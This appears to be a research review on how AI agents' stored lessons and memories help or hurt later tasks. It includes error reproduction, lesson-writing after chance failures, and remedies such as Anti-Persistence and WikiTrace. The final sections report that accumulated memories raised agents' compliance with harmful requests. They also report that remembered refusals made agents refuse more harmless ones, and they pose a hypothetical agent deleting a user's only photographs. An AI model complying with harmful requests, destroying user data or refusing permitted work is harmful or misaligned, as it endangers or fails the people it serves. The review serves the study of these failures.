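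In tests on coding, household tasks, computer administration and difficult exam questions, Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.8 per cent over the strongest earlier method. This figure counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds in any pass through the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the agent later failed tasks it had once solved. When the memory was frozen and the agent was given new tasks, the average gain in ordinary success rate was 2.8 per cent.

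The update also adjusts Q for every memory in the input, including any that the model did not use. A useful memory that happens to appear in a few failed runs may drop in the ranking and get fewer chances to recover, which is a form of the hot stove effect. Because Q tracks reward, it reflects harm only if the reward does.

### How a lesson differs from a penalty

Unlike a multiplier, which sets how much each unit of cost subtracts from the reward, a written lesson such as "check before deleting files" has no set weight. The model reads the lesson along with the task, the designer's instructions and its tools' output, and may follow it, ignore it or apply it where it doesn't belong. MemRL's values determine which memories the model reads, but not how much those memories affect its choices.

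In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering agents' memories. They deleted the content of lessons, scrambled important parts, or replaced it with unrelated advice or meaningless characters. They made similar changes to raw records, the full trajectories of successful runs.

ExpeL supplies both raw records and lessons. Damaging the records greatly reduced success on most tasks, but damaging the lessons usually made little difference. ReasoningBank supplies only lessons. Removing them lowered success on all four groups of web tasks tested, but when unrelated advice or meaningless characters replaced them, success was almost as high as with the lessons, and occasionally slightly higher. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from having any text in that position.

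The gap between raw records and lessons persisted as model size increased from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers saw similar patterns in newer commercial models. They suggest three causes: many lessons are vague, models rely more on their immediate context than on retrieved advice, and the model's existing knowledge is enough for some tasks.

These tests mainly measured average success, so they do not show that models ignore every lesson. If a lesson leads a model to pass five tasks it would have failed and fail five it would have passed, the average stays the same.

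### Gains and losses from the same method

The effect of a memory method also depends heavily on the model that uses it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, October 2026) compared current models with and without memory on three sets of simulated tasks: ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments). The researchers gave each agent with memory ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then froze its memory and tested it on new tasks. The table shows the percentage of new tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

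| Model | Tasks | No memory | Reflexion | ExpeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 29.3 | 46.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 22.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 70.4 | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | ALFWorld | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.7 |
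| Gemma-4-31B-it | WebShop | 43.3 | 50.0 | 38.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.3 |

On ALFWorld, ExpeL cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate by three-quarters but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's by a quarter. ExpeL did worse than no memory in three of the nine combinations. Reflexion did better than no memory in all nine, though in one case by only 0.3 percentage points. In ExpeL the same model writes the rules and later reads them, so it is unclear from these figures whether Llama-4-Scout wrote worse rules or used them badly.

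A method that raises average performance can still make an agent fail tasks it used to solve. Lee and colleagues therefore report two rates. Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent solves with memory, and regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it fails with memory. They classified each task as previously solved or failed by the majority result of three attempts without memory.

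An agent's results also vary by chance. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7 per cent of the tasks it had previously solved. ExpeL, ReasoningBank and a third method, Agent Workflow Memory, had similar or higher regression rates, but their gain rates were 7 to 14 percentage points above those of the repeated runs.

Memory raised the agent's average score over eight sets of tasks only slightly, from 79.5 to 80.3 with ExpeL and to 81.7 with ReasoningBank. ExpeL's average gain was small because it helped on some tasks and hurt on others. It raised the score on ScienceWorld from 83.7 to 91.9, but lowered it from 86.8 to 82.5 on customer-service tasks and from 56.3 to 51.0 on Minecraft crafting tasks with unfamiliar target items.

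Lee and colleagues also looked for the causes of 355 failures, across five memory systems, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. They used another language model to compare each failed run with a successful one:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong lesson | 70 |
| It applied a valid lesson outside its scope | 41 |
| It misused a valid lesson | 45 |
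| It followed one lesson when the memory held a better one | 28 |
| No visible link to any lesson | 171 |

In one of these failures, an incorrect ExpeL rule defined a household task as finished once the object was beside a lit lamp. The agent followed the rule and failed a task it could solve without memory. The counts are approximate because the judging model had access only to the agent's stated reasoning, which may not reveal what caused its choice.

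### Lessons drawn from bad luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) isolated one way a wrong lesson can arise by testing whether a lesson written after a chance failure makes a model abandon a good choice. The study is a single-author preprint, and Nakayashiki published the test materials and planned analysis before collecting the main results.

The test used 256 artificial situations, each with a recurring task and two tools that cost the same. A log listed the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93 per cent of them and the worse one in 50 to 70 per cent. In one situation, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2 to 83.8 per cent, so it should not change which tool the agent chooses.

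For each situation, Nakayashiki wrote a previous run in which an agent sensibly picked the better tool but got a temporary error. A model used a slightly modified version of ReasoningBank's failure instruction to write a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then read the task, the full log, the result of the previous run and the lesson, and named the tool it would use first next time. In other sessions, an irrelevant note or a lesson from a successful run replaced this lesson.

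Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool in 11.6 per cent of cases with the lesson from the failure, compared with 0.4 per cent with an irrelevant note and 0.4 per cent with a lesson from a success. Every session had the same log and the information that the previous run had failed, so the lesson added no new evidence about the tools.

In half of the situations, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in those situations and about 18 in the others. Without the statement, the error could be a sign of a continuing fault, so choosing the other tool is not clearly a mistake. The smaller effect is therefore better evidence of an error in reasoning. However, the two figures come from different situations, and the study did not test the effect of adding the statement to the same situation.

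The lesson also had little effect without a recent failure. When the agent in the fresh session received the same lesson but was told that the previous run had succeeded, it chose the worse tool in only 0.2 per cent of cases. The study did not test repeating the failure as a plain fact without advice, so part of the effect may come from mentioning the failure twice.

Some lessons were reasonable when written, but agents later applied them too broadly. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, an agent should try the other in the same run. In the next session, the agent used this lesson as a reason to start a new run with the worse tool, which raised the chance of failure from about 15 to 46 per cent. That tool had succeeded in 196 of 365 runs, compared with 309 for the better one. Grok 4.7 wrote a lesson that was itself misleading, headed "Do not pick a tool from long-run averages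 alone", even though failures were independent according to the log.

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instruction. The first added three sentences asking the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The second used the same instruction after both successes and failures and allowed the model to reply that nothing needed to change. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure.

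| Model | Ordinary lesson | Judge the decision | One instruction for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
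| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Both changes helped on average, and the second reduced the rate more. Neither made a clear difference for Mistral Large 4. The models differed too much for the average to predict how any one of them will behave. Each model read only its own lessons, so the effect of writing good lessons can't be separated from the effect of reading them carefully.

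The lessons that affected the models' choices were hard to recognise by their content. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67 per cent of its lessons from these failures but never chose it, while Grok 4.7 never named it but chose it in 10.5 per cent of cases. Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3 almost always disregarded a planted note that told them, without giving a reason, to use the worse tool, so a test of only whether a model resists planted orders would have missed the problem in both.

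Lessons from lucky successes did much less damage. When the previous run had used the worse tool and succeeded, models given the resulting lesson chose that tool again in 0.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent for models given an irrelevant note. This may be because the failure instruction encourages the model to recommend a change, but the study did not test this.

The remedies might also prevent agents from learning from failures that matter. In every situation tested, the failure was temporary and the better tool remained better. The study doesn't show whether a model that is free to recommend no change would still notice that a tool had really broken. No outside human reviewer has assessed the study, and language models did much of the design, analysis and checking.

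### How errors reproduce themselves

An agent can relearn a wrong lesson after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent that manages files has a stored rule to skip a certain check because the check wastes time. The agent skips the check in its next ten runs, most of which succeed anyway. If someone then deletes the rule, the ten trajectories remain in memory. The model may use them to write the same rule again, since the successful runs all skipped the check.

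An error in a stored lesson influences the agent's actions, which become part of new trajectories. A model then derives a new lesson from those trajectories, and the new lesson contains the same error. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. A program that scores lessons and deletes the worst ones can fail to stop it, because the program leaves the trajectories unchanged.

The evidence that error reproduction happens in practice is limited. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored lesson if runs that retrieved it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than runs that didn't. In most of the six combinations of model and task set, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because agents fail them more often and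 would write both the old and the new lessons while working on them. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the result as an association.

In a small experiment on 30 tasks involving everyday apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23 per cent of the time without advice, 40 per cent with correct written procedures and 20 per cent with incorrect ones. The difference between no advice and incorrect advice is about one task. The experiment was too short to show whether the agent would write the incorrect procedures down again.

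### Keeping the records and discarding the advice

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Anti-Persistence, which stores raw trajectories and their outcomes but does not keep the agent's interpretations of them. For each new task, the agent can write fresh guidance from the relevant trajectories, and the program deletes that guidance when the task ends.

The program first chooses how to use the trajectories. It can give them to the model as they are, or have the model extract useful actions from successes, make a plan from successes, or write warnings from failures. It looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and scores each option by

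average past reward + c √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of past tasks it found, n is how many of them used that option, and c is a constant. (If n is zero, the formula uses 1.) The average gives more weight to recent and closely related tasks. The second term favours options with little evidence. With N = 10, it is 1.52c for an option used once and 0.68c for one used five times. The program therefore retests options that did badly early on, which gives them some protection against being dropped after bad luck.

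The next table shows the average results over the nine combinations of model and task set. Model calls are the number of times the agent queried the language model per task.

| What the memory keeps | Tasks completed | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectories | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Lessons | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Both | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Raw trajectories, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% | 9.3 |

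Reflexion averaged 52.9 per cent. In seven of the nine combinations, Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate of the methods tested. It made only slightly fewer model calls, and fewer calls aren't always better, because an agent that gives up early also makes few.

Wang and colleagues then let the agent write guidance in the same way but store it for later tasks. This lowered success in all four combinations tested:

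| Model | Tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

For Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, storing the guidance removed the whole benefit of memory, leaving the agent no better than the one with no memory, which completed 29.3 per cent of the tasks. This is good evidence that advice written for one task can be harmful on another, but weaker evidence for error reproduction, because direct reuse of bad advice would have the same effect.

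Checking lessons before storing them had mixed results. In a test with Qwen3-Coder-Next on WebShop, a second model, GPT-5.5, reviewed each new lesson. This raised the success rate from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent for an agent that stored only lessons. But adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes testing lessons on other tasks before storing them, because a lesson that helps with the task it came from may hurt performance on others. It also reports that narrowing when such lessons apply can fix some of them without losing their useful content.

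Anti-Persistence does not break the cycle completely, because temporary guidance still influences what the agent does and the resulting trajectory stays in memory. In the file-management example, deleting the guidance would not remove from memory the ten runs in which the agent skipped the check.

### Lessons linked to their evidence

Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, lets the agent check lessons by linking each one to a short explanation of why the run it came from succeeded or failed, and to the full trajectory. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open the linked records when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails.

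In one Minecraft task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The WikiTrace agent opened the records, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no records followed the wrong lesson and failed.

WikiTrace had the highest average score on all eight sets of tasks. It averaged 90.2 overall, compared with 87.0 for an agent that had the same lessons but not the records or the instruction to check them. Regression fell from 6.5 to 4.5 per cent, and each task cost about 17 per cent more to run. The advantage was smaller with a different model on three of the task sets, where the scores were 92.7 and 90.9.

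Reading the records can't explain all of this improvement. On the three text-based benchmarks, WikiTrace agents opened a record in 22 per cent of runs on easy tasks and 44 per cent on hard ones. Even in runs where they opened no records, they did better than agents with lessons alone. In those runs they reported using 19 to 28 per cent fewer lessons, so the instruction to check may have made them more selective. The records themselves seemed to help most when something had gone wrong. Agents that opened a record after a problem led the comparison agents by 10.4 points, while those that opened one without a problem led by 3.7.

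In these experiments, lessons from failed runs alone gave better results on the Minecraft and science tasks than lessons from successful runs alone, and using both was best. But lessons from failures also made agents fail more tasks they had previously solved. Without access to the records, an agent with only these lessons failed 9.3 per cent of such tasks in Minecraft and 9.4 per cent in science. Access to the records lowered these figures to 7.1 and 8.9 per cent.

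A link lets the agent check a lesson, but the lesson may still be wrong. The initial input also grows with every lesson, so a large memory would need some way to select which lessons to include. Lee and colleagues built each memory once, from runs made without memory, so their results can't show whether the links would prevent error reproduction over many rounds.

### When the recorded error did harm

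Nearly all these experiments define an error as an unsuccessful run, which is a poor measure of harm. Suppose an agent told to free up disk space deletes a user's only copy of some photographs. If the test checks only the disk space, the run counts as a success. ReasoningBank would then prompt the model to write down what worked, and MemRL would raise the value of any memory that had suggested the deletion.

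Published tests of lessons from harmful errors are hard to find. *LiSA* (2026) notes that methods for storing experience usually learn from task success, and describes adaptive memory for safety guardrails as "relatively underexplored". A guardrail is a check that allows or blocks an agent's actions, and a single badly chosen memory could make it allow a leak of private data. *AutoSpec* (2026) comes closer to learning from harm because it develops safety rules from records of agents' actions labeled safe or unsafe. Deleting a user's security keys therefore counts as unsafe even if the agent completes its task. However, *AutoSpec* produces explicit rules rather than notes that a model is free to interpret.

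Other work examines how memory can cause harm. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) includes cases where an agent repeats one of its own stored actions in a situation where that action is unsafe. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes agents that treat a stored explanation of one outcome as a general rule. It also describes memories that present risky behaviour as normal, such as driving in the emergency lane at rush hour.

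The closest large experiment is in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let agents build up memories from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. When the memories came from a fixed set of earlier runs, compliance rose for all seven models on all three safety tests. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests that succeeded when agents kept adding to their memories. The last column shows the results when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length.

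| Model | Without memories | With memories | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories therefore mattered much more than the length of the input. The memories mostly described how to complete tasks and rarely when to stop. Giving agents more of them made the agents less safe. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

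When agents also met harmful tasks and remembered refusing them, they complied less often with later harmful requests but refused more harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues studied remembered refusals, so their results don't show whether an agent that had deleted someone's photographs would learn to make a backup first, stop deleting files, or repeat the mistake.
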